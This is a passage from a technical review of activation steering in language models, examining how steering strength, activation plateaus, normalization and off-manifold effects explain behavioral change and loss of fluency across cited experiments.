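*FearCaut-Qwen* rejects scaling by activation length for another reason. Under that scaling, a coefficient of 1 would have made the push about seven times as long as the natural difference between fearful and neutral examples, and the researchers expected this to produce garbled text. They used the length of the difference as their unit instead. This is partly a matter of labeling, since c = 0.14 under activation scaling would give about the same push as one of their units. But the push's length relative to the activation determines how far the activation turns, while its length relative to the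 difference shows how far the push goes beyond the examples used to build the vector. If the natural difference is 14 percent of the activation's length at one layer and 28 percent at another, c = 0.28 gives a push twice as long as the difference at the first layer and equal to it at the second.

### Late layers in Gemma-2

Khan and colleagues used the same raw coefficients at several depths. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that never reached their refusal threshold rose from 12 percent at layer 20 to 27 percent at layer 22. In Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 3 percent at layer 20 to 46 percent at layer 36. Many of the features that never reached the threshold at layer 36 still affected refusals at a coefficient of −20. Higher thresholds at later layers are consistent with activations getting longer while the added vector stays the same length, although the features also differed from layer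 to layer.

When steered at layer 24, Gemma-2-2B produced so much degenerate text that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis, whereas this pattern would predict a weaker response. They attribute the degenerate text to activation length, which they give as about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22. They say the same coefficients therefore applied about 2.5 times more force at layer 24.

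This explanation conflicts with the paper's equation, which adds αv to the activation without first multiplying αv by the activation's norm. With that equation and feature directions of norm 1, a coefficient of 20 has a relative strength of 27 percent at layer 22 and 11 percent at layer 24, so the push should have become weaker. The description of the procedure doesn't include multiplying by the norm either, so it is unclear what the code did.

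Even if the code did multiply α by the norm, the explanation would be incomplete. The added vector and the activation would both be 2.5 times as long at layer 24, so the vector would turn the activation by the same angle. For the explanation to work, the multiplier would have to grow faster than the norm of a typical activation, which could happen if a few tokens with very large activation norms inflated it.

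The thresholds don't show whether the code multiplied by the norm. At layer 22, the average threshold was 3.84 among the features that reached it. Adding a perpendicular direction of length 1 at that strength would turn the activation by 3 degrees under the published equation, or by 75 degrees if the code multiplied by the norm. Three degrees seems very small for a 10-point rise in refusals, but 75 degrees seems too large for the text to stay readable. The collapse might also have little to do with length, because layer 24 is 92 percent of the way through the model and a feature direction added there acts almost directly on the unembedding. Measuring how much each push lengthened the activations, as *Steering grids* did, would show which version the code used.

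## Why small pushes may do little: perturbation experiments inside the network

If the sublayers after the steering point dampen small pushes, behavior will change little at low α even when measured in log-odds, which rules out the softmax as the cause. To look for such damping, researchers alter one activation early in a model and measure how much the output changes. They have found activation plateaus, which are ranges over which changing an activation hardly affects the output.

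### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text and rotated the last token's activation near the start of the model in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They changed right away when the rotation started from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

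Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus from the theory of superposition, which holds that models represent more features than an activation has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature causes a faint false signal along many others. A network that computes with such features needs error correction, a way to suppress these faint signals. A push in a random direction spreads thinly over thousands of features and might stay below the cutoff for each. They warned that there could be simpler explanations, and that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

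Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. Their prompts came in pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". If A and B are the last token's activations after the first layer, they replaced A with

A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. The output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped toward the second prompt's around the middle, and then changed little again. In the few pairs they examined this way, the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar path, so the softmax didn't create these plateaus.

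Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so plateaus are learned rather than an automatic result of the architecture. In the smallest Qwen2 model, similar prompts (one ending in "a cloud of mist", the other in "a cloud of dust") also gave nearly straight lines, but in larger ones the results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less. Janiak and colleagues also saw similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

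Even on a plateau, a small push has a small effect. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues found that the final-layer activation changes slowly and linearly at first. On paths between real activations, this linear stretch covered about 30 percent of the distance on average, and the steepest change usually came between 30 and 70 percent of the way along.

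Heimersheim and Mendel also found that part of the apparent flatness can come from the measure they used, KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It gave a step-like curve even when they altered the activation just before the unembedding, with no layers left to damp the change. KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and grows with the square of a small change, so it always starts flat. The 40-degree figure is based on KL divergence, so it probably makes the plateau look flatter than it is. The contrast between real and artificial activations is more reliable, because they measured both in the same way.

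### How layers sharpen the boundary

In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce plateaus. They used pairs like "The house was big" and "The house was in" and moved the last token's activation between the two. At each step they computed

relative distance = (distance to A's output) / (distance to A's output + distance to B's output)

which runs from 0 at the first prompt's output to 1 at the second's. Some pairs gave fairly straight curves, but they concentrated on pairs with clear plateaus.

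They first recorded the relative distance at every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary between them a little sharper. They then kept the recording point at the last layer and altered the activation at different depths. The boundary was sharper when they altered the activation earlier. Finally, they kept the gap between the two points fixed and moved both through the model, to separate the effect of the number of layers crossed from the effect of their position. Crossing more layers sharpened the boundary at every starting depth, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

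Next, the researchers froze one kind of sublayer at a time. They replaced the attention output at every layer with its average over the whole path, so that it no longer varied with the change. The plateaus mostly survived this, but they vanished when the MLP outputs were frozen instead, so the MLPs must respond to the altered activation for plateaus to form.

However, this design changes few of attention's inputs. Both prompts have the same earlier tokens, whose activations never change in the experiment. Attention can weight those tokens differently, but the information it copies from each one stays the same. Steering at many positions changes that information too, so attention could matter more in that case.

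Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured how much each MLP's output responds to a tiny change in its input. This sensitivity peaked near the boundary in layer after layer, and many MLP units switched between positive and negative there. Janiak and colleagues had found that hundreds or thousands of units could switch along a path with a single jump, so the jump doesn't mark one unit turning on.

Mild effects in single layers can add up to a sharp boundary. Suppose x is an activation's position between A and B, from 0 at A to 1 at B, and each layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. This invented rule leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other position toward the nearer end.

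| Starting position | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The curve is only 1.5 times as steep at the midpoint after one layer, but 3.4 times as steep after three. By then, a push that initially covered 30 percent of the distance to B covers 4 percent. The rule exaggerates the flatness near A and B, where Giglemiani and colleagues measured a small but steady slope.

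### Plateaus without LayerNorm

Each MLP in GPT-2 reads a normalized input, so the effect attributed to the MLPs in the freezing experiment might come from normalization. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the test on a GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had built for *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Where LayerNorm would divide each activation by its own standard deviation, this model divides by a fixed average. Making this change everywhere at once ruined the model, so Baroni and colleagues converted one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also trained the model to keep the standard deviation similar across tokens. Its final cross-entropy on web text was 0.014 higher than that of a copy they fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place.

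The plateau curves were almost identical with and without LayerNorm, so normalization isn't necessary for plateaus. But Shinkle and Heimersheim caution that the model had learned its plateaus with LayerNorm present, and other parts could have taken over LayerNorm's role during fine-tuning. A model trained without it from the start might behave differently. They also note that the plateaus were slightly less sharp without LayerNorm, perhaps because fine-tuning hadn't fully repaired the damage from removing it.

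In ordinary models, normalization may still help sharpen the boundary. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activations became shorter near it. Normalization divides by an activation's length, so it magnifies changes more when the activation is shorter. This also happens when an activation points against the steering vector and steering moves it through its shortest point.

Baroni and colleagues' other tests also suggest that later sublayers make the response nonlinear even without LayerNorm. In one test, they estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logits in GPT-2 small by treating the final normalization as linear. The estimates were off by 49 percent on average in the original model and exact in the version without LayerNorm. Attribution patching, a linear estimate that also includes effects through later layers, was not significantly more accurate without LayerNorm.

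### Directions that break the plateau sooner

Random directions are a poor substitute for steering vectors, which point toward a concept. Heimersheim and Mendel found shorter plateaus when they moved toward another real activation than in a random direction, but they later lost confidence in this comparison because of a problem with the random baseline.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the idea with 33 difference-of-means vectors for Gemma-2-9B, covering concepts such as wealth and gender as well as natural and programming languages. In 30 five-token prompts, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 toward each vector, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves this later activation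 by more than a set threshold.

If the model's error correction favors features, a push along one concept should break the plateau sooner than an equal push split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe this preference with an exponent, p. Suppose a push of length 1 along either concept is just enough to break the plateau. The length needed for an even mixture is then

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

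At p = 2, the mixture also needs a length of 1, so the model is no more sensitive to the separate concepts than to the mixture. As p grows without limit, the required length approaches 1.41, which means each concept has an independent threshold.

| Type of direction | Average p |
|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
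| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 |
| Main axes of variation in activations | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The fourth row is the most informative control because its directions come from the same averaging method but without a shared concept. For concept vectors, p stayed above 2 in five other models, for pushes at layers 5, 10 and 20, at other token positions, and when the researchers added the vector instead of rotating toward it. Rotating the concept vectors toward random directions gradually lowered p to 2.

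This preference is consistent but small. The median p for pairs of concept vectors was 2.30, so an even mixture has to go only about 5 percent further than either concept alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect p to be higher for the model's true features, which difference-of-means vectors only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which means an even mixture has to go 12 to 15 percent further.

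The exponent also doesn't show why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could come from a general robustness learned in training, or from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region of ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p was not enough to find features.

For steering, the plateau's length matters more than this small preference. Rotations of 20 to 30 degrees at layer 2 made Gemma's completions mention women or poverty while remaining readable. If the vector were perpendicular to the activation, those angles would mean relative strengths of 0.36 to 0.58. A concept vector can therefore take effect well below 40 degrees, though the two results come from different models and measures.

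### Curvature with respect to the steering vector

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studied the response at a typical steering strength instead of looking for a threshold. For each task, the researchers picked a first word that signals the desired behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss as the negative log probability of that word. They measured the loss's curvature (how quickly its slope changes) as the steering vector moves in different directions.

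They did this for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks, including sentiment and sycophancy, at three layers each. In all 36 cases, curvature depended strongly on direction, with the largest value between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. The exact ratios are uncertain. In one case, running more steps of the estimation method raised the estimate from 766 to 1,488.

The 15 most curved directions, called sharp, contained only 1 to 5 percent of a difference-of-means vector's squared length. Removing this part lowers the maximum possible curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. But this factor doesn't measure how much straighter steering becomes, because it compares the sharpest direction in the whole space with the sharpest one left after removal, and the original vector lies mostly outside the sharp directions. For example, if 5 percent of the vector's squared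 length is sharp and the factor is 4, the vector's own curvature before removal is at most 1.15 times the maximum after removal.

Removing the sharp part changed the generated text. At α = 3 on one Mistral layer, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 200 prompts, the cleaned vector did better on sycophancy in all ten cases, but the largest gain was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one Llama test, the sharp part was 2.6 percent of the squared length of v, and removing it cut the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions by a factor of three to four, so a small component of v can evidently have a large effect on the output.

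Azizi and colleagues argue that sharp directions oppose the intended behavior. Steering along them made the wrong answer more likely than the right one on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. Random directions did the same on 60 to 86 percent of inputs in most cases, which means many of the rates for sharp directions aren't unusual.

High curvature also isn't evidence of a plateau or a threshold. The loss includes a softmax, so it would be curved even if every logit changed linearly with v. Azizi and colleagues split the curvature into a part that depends on how sensitive the logits are and a part that comes from curvature in the logits themselves. They expect the first part to dominate, so their measurements mainly identify directions with large effects on the logits. They measured the curvature at α = 1 and note that a local approximation may fail at large α. Such an approximation is no better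 suited to finding a threshold below 1.

### From altered activations to steering

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) connected plateaus to steering more directly. They rotated activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B and measured how fast the activation a few layers later moved. On a path between two real activations, the later activation moved slowly near each end and quickly in between. They call the slow regions basins. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared a single basin.

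Another experiment used a difference-of-means vector at layer 16 of Llama, pointing from English Wikipedia text to Chinese. Rotating an English activation in this direction moved it across a plateau boundary, from one basin into another. The model's top prediction was usually English text in the first basin and Chinese in the second.

If steering works by crossing that boundary, the right strength should differ from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues set the strength separately for each token, aiming for the slowest point of the second basin. They then counted how often the steered model's next token was Chinese.

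| How they chose the strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector, α = 1 | 59% | 59% |
| One tuned coefficient | 68% | 75% |
| Second basin, separately for each token | 69% | 78% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trying many | 79% | 82% |

Basins predict useful strengths, but using them improves on a single tuned coefficient by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Some of that gain may come just from adjusting the strength for each token. A method that gave every token the same concept score might also have beaten the single coefficient, but the comparison doesn't include one.

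The language experiment is also an easy case. Chinese text is common in training data, so steering toward it leads to a region of activation space that training covered well. Adding a vector for joy or honesty may not lead to a comparable region. A path between two real activations reaches a second plateau by design, but a steered activation keeps most of its original content and may not resemble any real one. Plateau experiments are therefore better evidence about why a steering curve starts slowly than about why it levels off.

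Most of these experiments altered activations after one or two layers, while steering usually happens in the middle of the model, where fewer layers remain to damp the change. When Janiak and colleagues moved the change from layer 1 to layer 7 in a 28-layer Qwen2 model, the curve became smoother but kept a clear jump. At equal relative strength, the effect of steering should therefore grow more slowly at first in early layers than in late ones. Khan and colleagues found instead that refusal thresholds rose with depth, but they didn't hold relative strength equal.

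Steering many tokens at once could also weaken the plateau. Attention can combine small pushes from many positions, as in Zhu and Zhu's formula, and may do so before the MLPs have suppressed them. The plateau experiments changed one position at a time, so they can't rule this out.

A plateau in the steering response should make the log-odds rise slowly at first and then faster. The average log-odds curves that Xu and colleagues measured typically don't start slowly. Plateaus therefore seem to add little to the slow start of the average probability curves, and the softmax remains the simpler explanation for it. Averaging could still hide plateaus on individual prompts.

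## Why strong steering damages fluency: tests of the off-manifold explanation

At high α the text breaks down, and researchers usually attribute this to strong steering pushing activations off-manifold. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, inside a larger space. An activation has thousands of entries, but ordinary text seems to produce activations in only a small part of the space of possible activations. Training shaped the later layers to work in that part and did little to determine what they do elsewhere. Adding a large αv moves the activation out of that part, and the later layers then make bad predictions.

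To support this explanation, tests must show that steered activations are unusual and that being unusual is what damages the text. At high α, the activations are almost certainly unusual. At a relative strength of 4, adding a vector v perpendicular to the original activation leaves the result within 14 degrees of v, whatever the prompt. The causal claim is harder to test because much else about the activation also changes with α.

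### How far an activation is from ordinary ones

The length of αv is a poor measure of how unusual the steered activation is, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. If activations have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 20 along another, an αv of length 10 moves the activation five standard deviations if it points along the first axis, but only half of one if it points along the second.

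Vogels and colleagues collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behavior and keep only the main axes of variation. They set a limit at the distance within which 95 percent of these activations fall. For each token, their method solves a quadratic equation for the largest steering strength α that keeps the steered activation inside the limit. Averaged over seven datasets, this controlled behavior better than a fixed coefficient of 1 or 1.5 in all six models tested, and they report that the text didn't collapse. But any cap on α protects the text, and adjusting the strength for each token could help for reasons other than keeping activations on the manifold. They also judged the text by its perplexity, which multiple studies cited in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found unreliable.

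The Mahalanobis distance also misses some differences from real activations. It doesn't change when an activation is pushed along an axis that the method has dropped. The artificial activations in Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment would also have ordinary distances, because they matched real ones in mean and covariance, but unlike real ones they showed no plateau.

How far off-manifold a steered activation appears also depends on which activations it is compared with. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method checks each token's activation in Llama-3.3-70B against a threshold for honesty and moves those below it to a set point along the steering direction. The best set point was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response, yet a judge rated the text's coherence at 87 out of 100, compared with 95 for the unsteered model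 with an honest prompt. The standard deviation was calculated from activations averaged over whole responses, which vary less than those of single tokens, so the same point would be less extreme relative to individual tokens.

The same study tracked how far ordinary steering moved the activations and how natural the resulting text was. A system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and the vector steered it toward the opposite behavior. The researchers measured naturalness by the cross-entropy of the steered text under an unsteered model prompted to behave well, with lower values meaning more natural text. As α rose, the activations moved steadily further from where they started. For compassion, however, cross-entropy was lowest near the best coefficient, 2. Up to that point, larger shifts made the text more natural, presumably because they moved the activations toward those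 of a compassionate answer. Moving activations further from their original values therefore doesn't always move them further from ordinary ones.

Steering the model toward compassion lowered its MMLU accuracy from 82 percent to about 75 percent at the best coefficient and to below 25 percent at the highest ones. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so at the highest coefficients the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

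### A decay factor inferred from the curve

Xu and colleagues turned the off-manifold explanation into equations for their preference and utility curves. They assume that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which describes how well the later layers can process it and which falls with distance from the manifold. Let D(α) be the average validity at coefficient α. Then

preference log-odds = (aα + s) × D(α) + b

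utility log-odds = u × D(α) + b′

Here a is the shift in log-odds per unit of α, s and u are the contributions of the unsteered activation, and b and b′ are constants. Steering raises preference through aα, but the fall in D eventually cancels the gain. Utility has no such term, because Xu and colleagues assume that v is nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines utility. It can change only through D. For the decay, they chose

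D(α) = (1 + (α − c)² / L)^(−r)

where c is the coefficient at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far it can go before validity drops, and r sets how steeply validity drops after that. Positive and negative coefficients get separate values of c, L and r.

The equations fit very well, with R² above 0.95 for most of the preference curves and typically above 0.97 for utility. But the preference equation has nine adjustable constants (a, s, b and two sets of c, L and r) and the utility equation has eight, which is a lot for smooth curves with a bend or two. Changing r alone can produce quite different shapes, as in the invented example below, where a = 2, L = 16 and s, b and c are zero.

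| α | Preference log-odds, r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 22.5 | 7.9 | 1.0 |

The log-odds keep climbing when r is 0.25, level off when it is 0.5, and rise and fall when it is 1. A good fit to any of these shapes would count as support for the model.

A harder test is to fit the constants on one set of questions and predict the curve for another. For vectors, the utility predictions were accurate, with R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases. The preference predictions were less accurate. On the AxBench concepts, their R² fell to between 0.65 and 0.80, compared with 0.93 to 0.99 when Xu and colleagues refitted the constants on the new questions. For the difference-of-means vector for psychopathy in Gemma, R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average at every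 α. Some loss of accuracy is expected because s depends on the prompt and the AxBench test sets had only eight examples per concept. The equation seems to describe the general shape of the curves, but constants fitted on one set of questions don't always work for another.

The more basic problem is that nobody measured validity. Xu and colleagues inferred D from the same curves it is supposed to explain. Their equations also allow different Ds for preference and utility, although the hypothesis suggests that both depend on the same damage. A much stricter test would be to take D from the utility curve and use it to predict where the preference curve bends, with only three constants left to adjust.

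Normalization alone leads to the same equation. When an experimenter steers just before the final normalization with a v perpendicular to h, and g is the relative strength, the formula for the log-odds of two competing tokens becomes

log-odds = (unsteered log-odds + g × log-odds from v alone) × (1 + g²)^(−1/2)

This is Xu and colleagues' preference equation with r = 0.5, b = 0, c = 0 and L = ‖h‖²/‖v‖². If v isn't perpendicular to h, c becomes the coefficient at which the steered activation is shortest. The factor they call validity then comes only from dividing by the length of a longer activation, so it doesn't require a manifold.

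A high R² is therefore not evidence for the manifold hypothesis over normalization, but the fitted constants might be. If normalization is the explanation, r is 0.5, c and L have the same values on both sides of zero, and L depends on lengths that an experimenter can measure before the sweep. The manifold hypothesis doesn't constrain r, c or L in these ways. The comparison would be only approximate for Xu and colleagues' data, because they steered in middle layers.

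They also used their analysis to design a training method, SPLIT, which widens the preference gap while keeping both prepared answers probable. In Gemma, its vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on AxBench's combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the next-best vector method. In Qwen, the two methods were practically tied. SPLIT's loss doesn't measure distance from ordinary activations, so its success doesn't show that this distance matters.

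### Moving steered activations back

If unusual activations cause the damage, making them ordinary again should repair the text. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tried this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They recorded a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text, mixed each with random noise, and trained the diffusion model to remove the noise. To do this well, the diffusion model must learn what ordinary activations look like.

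They checked the diffusion model by generating activations from pure noise and comparing 50,000 of them with real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which is smaller when two sets have more similar averages and covariances. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for the largest diffusion model and 1.99 for activations rebuilt by an SAE, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. The match was looser for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at 5.93 for the diffusion model, 6.91 for the SAE and 2.60 between real samples.

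To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it half-and-half with noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the activation's details, and the model replaces them with typical ones. Ideally, this removes the abnormal details but leaves the concept, which is strong enough to survive the noise. The diffusion model receives neither the prompt nor the steering vector, so it relies only on what it learned about ordinary activations.

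The correction gave higher concept scores at equal fluency for positive sentiment, for 500 randomly chosen SAE features and for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Luo and colleagues present the gain as curves of concept against fluency, so there is no single figure for it, but their matched examples show how much more steering the correction allowed:

| Steering target | Coefficient without correction | With correction | Fluency |
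|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 out of 100 for both |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | Equal (average negative log-likelihood 2.6) |
| SAE features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |

The coefficients for sentiment and SAE features are relative strengths. In one sentiment example, the uncorrected model repeated "I was a very good student" until the text ended, while the corrected model began a story about a little girl. But a higher coefficient doesn't necessarily make the concept stronger, because the correction may remove some of the steering.

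If the correction shortened αv by the same proportion everywhere, it would have the same effect as a smaller α, and the steered model would only move along its original tradeoff curve between concept and fluency. The model moved to a better curve, so the correction must do something else. It may shorten the push by different amounts for different tokens, or it may add the other changes that normally accompany the concept in real text. Only the second possibility clearly supports the off-manifold explanation. Comparing the correction with a method that gives every token the same concept score, without a diffusion model, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

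The results with larger diffusion models are more specific evidence for the off-manifold explanation. Luo and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and used them to correct steered activations. The models that had learned the distribution of activations better also improved sentiment steering more, as the explanation predicts. The benefit was greatest at relative strengths of 1 and above, where steered activations should be least like ordinary ones.

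Even with the correction, fluency stayed low at these strengths, at 34 out of 100 in the evil example. The correction may be imperfect, since it makes even unsteered activations slightly worse. It also handles each token separately, so it can produce an activation that is ordinary by itself but doesn't fit the tokens before it.

Eshraghi and colleagues used simpler safeguards. They restored each activation's original length, capped its component along v and penalized repeated tokens. Perplexity in Gemma-2 2B fell from about 82 to 30, and repetition fell by about two-thirds. They attribute this to keeping activations on the manifold, but the repetition penalty acts on the choice of tokens, not on activations. Because they applied all three safeguards at once, the result doesn't show which ones helped.

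One can also build the correction into the model. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, trained transformers in which a bottleneck passes only a small set of active features to each MLP and drops the rest of the activation. Steering reached higher concept scores in these models than in ordinary ones with similar language-modeling loss, and fluency declined more gradually. The bottleneck may help by discarding the abnormal parts of a steered activation. But the steering vectors may just have been better, because these models compute directly with the steered features, while the vectors for the ordinary models came from an SAE trained afterwards.

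### Following a curve instead of a straight line

If ordinary activations lie on a curved surface, steering in a straight line will eventually leave it, and a path that follows the curve should do less harm. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) look for such paths with kernel PCA, which computes new coordinates from products of an activation's entries so that some curved patterns in the original space become straight. They add the steering vector in the new coordinates, convert the result back, and restore the part of the activation that the new coordinates didn't capture.

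One test for curvature divides the length of the shortest path between two activations along a learned surface by the straight-line distance between them. The ratio was often far above 1. However, the path length is defined in the scale of the activations, while the straight-line distance is defined in the internal coordinates of the network that learned the surface. If that network only multiplied its coordinates by 10, the ratio would be 10 even on a flat surface, so a high ratio is weak evidence that the activations curve.

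The synthetic test is clearer. Raval and colleagues placed two groups of points on a sphere in 512 dimensions and steered from one group to the other. On a nearly flat sphere, straight and curved paths did about equally well. On the most strongly curved spheres, the curved paths deviated about a third as far from the surface as the straight ones. This shows that the method can follow a curved surface if there is one.

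The results in language models are mixed. The upper four rows of the table show the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behavior. The lower four show the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
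| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved paths did better than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, and worse only on corrigibility (accepting correction from humans) in Llama. On free text they did better in three comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four; the rudeness score in Llama fell from 85.7 to 26.1. Straight steering hardly changed Phi's multiple-choice answers, but the push may have been too small. The straight vector has length 1, so the same coefficient could be weak in a model whose activations have large norms.

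These scores also measure the behavior, not the quality of the text. A curved path could work better because it picks a better direction for each activation. Raval and colleagues' analysis suggests this, since the local steering directions for different clusters of prompts differed considerably from the single global vector. If so, the result is useful for steering but does little to explain why strong steering damages fluency.

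*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) examines the model's outputs directly, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a surface fitted to the activations gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering along a straight path did. Extreme strength alone can't explain the straight path's outputs, because a straight path between two points on a circle passes through the inside of the circle. But weekdays have an unusually tidy structure, which most concepts may lack.

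### A shrinking share for the prompt

The rival explanation, which does not assume a manifold, is that the later layers work properly but their input no longer contains enough information for a sensible sentence. This could happen because normalization shrinks the original content of a sublayer's input as αv grows.

Most of the evidence fits both the off-manifold explanation and the normalization explanation. Both predict that utility declines as α rises, that MMLU accuracy collapses, and that limiting the steering keeps the text fluent. At very large α, the normalization explanation is more specific, because it predicts which output the model approaches, while the off-manifold explanation predicts only that the output will be bad.

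Cases where activations turn by the same angle but suffer different amounts of damage can distinguish the two accounts. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steered with the output vectors of single MLP neurons and recorded the relative strength at which the text collapsed into repetition or scrambled words. This happened at 1.4 to 1.7 in Qwen and Llama models, an angle of 54 to 60 degrees, but at only 0.31 in Gemma, or 17 degrees.

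Liu's explanation of the collapse by normalization is too strong. It holds that the sublayers' input is by then fixed to the steering direction whatever the prompt. But at the collapse points for Qwen and Llama, the next sublayer still receives 51 to 58 percent of the original content. For Gemma it receives 96 percent, and a loss of 4 percent can hardly explain why the text breaks down.

Liu links the difference to the way Gemma's activations cluster around one shared direction. Suppose this direction accounts for 95 percent of an activation's squared length. The part that varies with the text is then only 22 percent as long as the whole activation, and a push with a relative strength of 0.31 is 1.4 times as long as that part. Normalization doesn't change this ratio, because it rescales the push and the varying part equally. The damage in Gemma seems to depend on the size of the push relative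 to the ordinary variation among activations, which the Mahalanobis distance is meant to measure. This favors the off-manifold explanation, at least if "off-manifold" loosely means far away relative to natural variation. But the evidence comes from a single model family, and Gemma's extra normalization could also contribute.

Luo and colleagues' correction also favors the off-manifold explanation, because normalization alone does not explain why better knowledge of ordinary activations improves the trade-off between concept and fluency. But they saw the largest benefit at relative strengths of 1 or more, where normalization after a perpendicular push cuts the original content in the next sublayer's input by at least 29 percent, so both causes probably contribute there. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations. Recording that loss throughout a coefficient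 sweep would measure how unusual the activations are without relying on the generated text, and would show whether fluency follows the loss more closely than it follows relative strength.

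## Experiments that separate the angle of steering from its size

Adding αv turns an activation toward v and also changes its length. Newer methods control the angle and the length separately, so experimenters can test which changes the behavior and which damages the text.

### Rotation within a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen rotate every activation within the same plane. One axis, b₁, is a difference-of-means direction. They compute a candidate before each sublayer and keep the one most similar to the others. The other axis, b₂, is perpendicular to b₁ and follows the main way in which the candidates vary. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, steering to an angle θ replaces p with a vector of the same length at that angle:

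new h = h − p + (length of p) × (cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂)

The angle θ can cover a full circle, but the activation as a whole turns much less, because everything outside the plane stays the same. The activation's concept score along b₁ is cos θ times the length of p divided by the length of h. If p is 30 percent as long as h, the score stays between −0.3 and 0.3, and a half-turn in the plane turns the whole activation by only 35 degrees.

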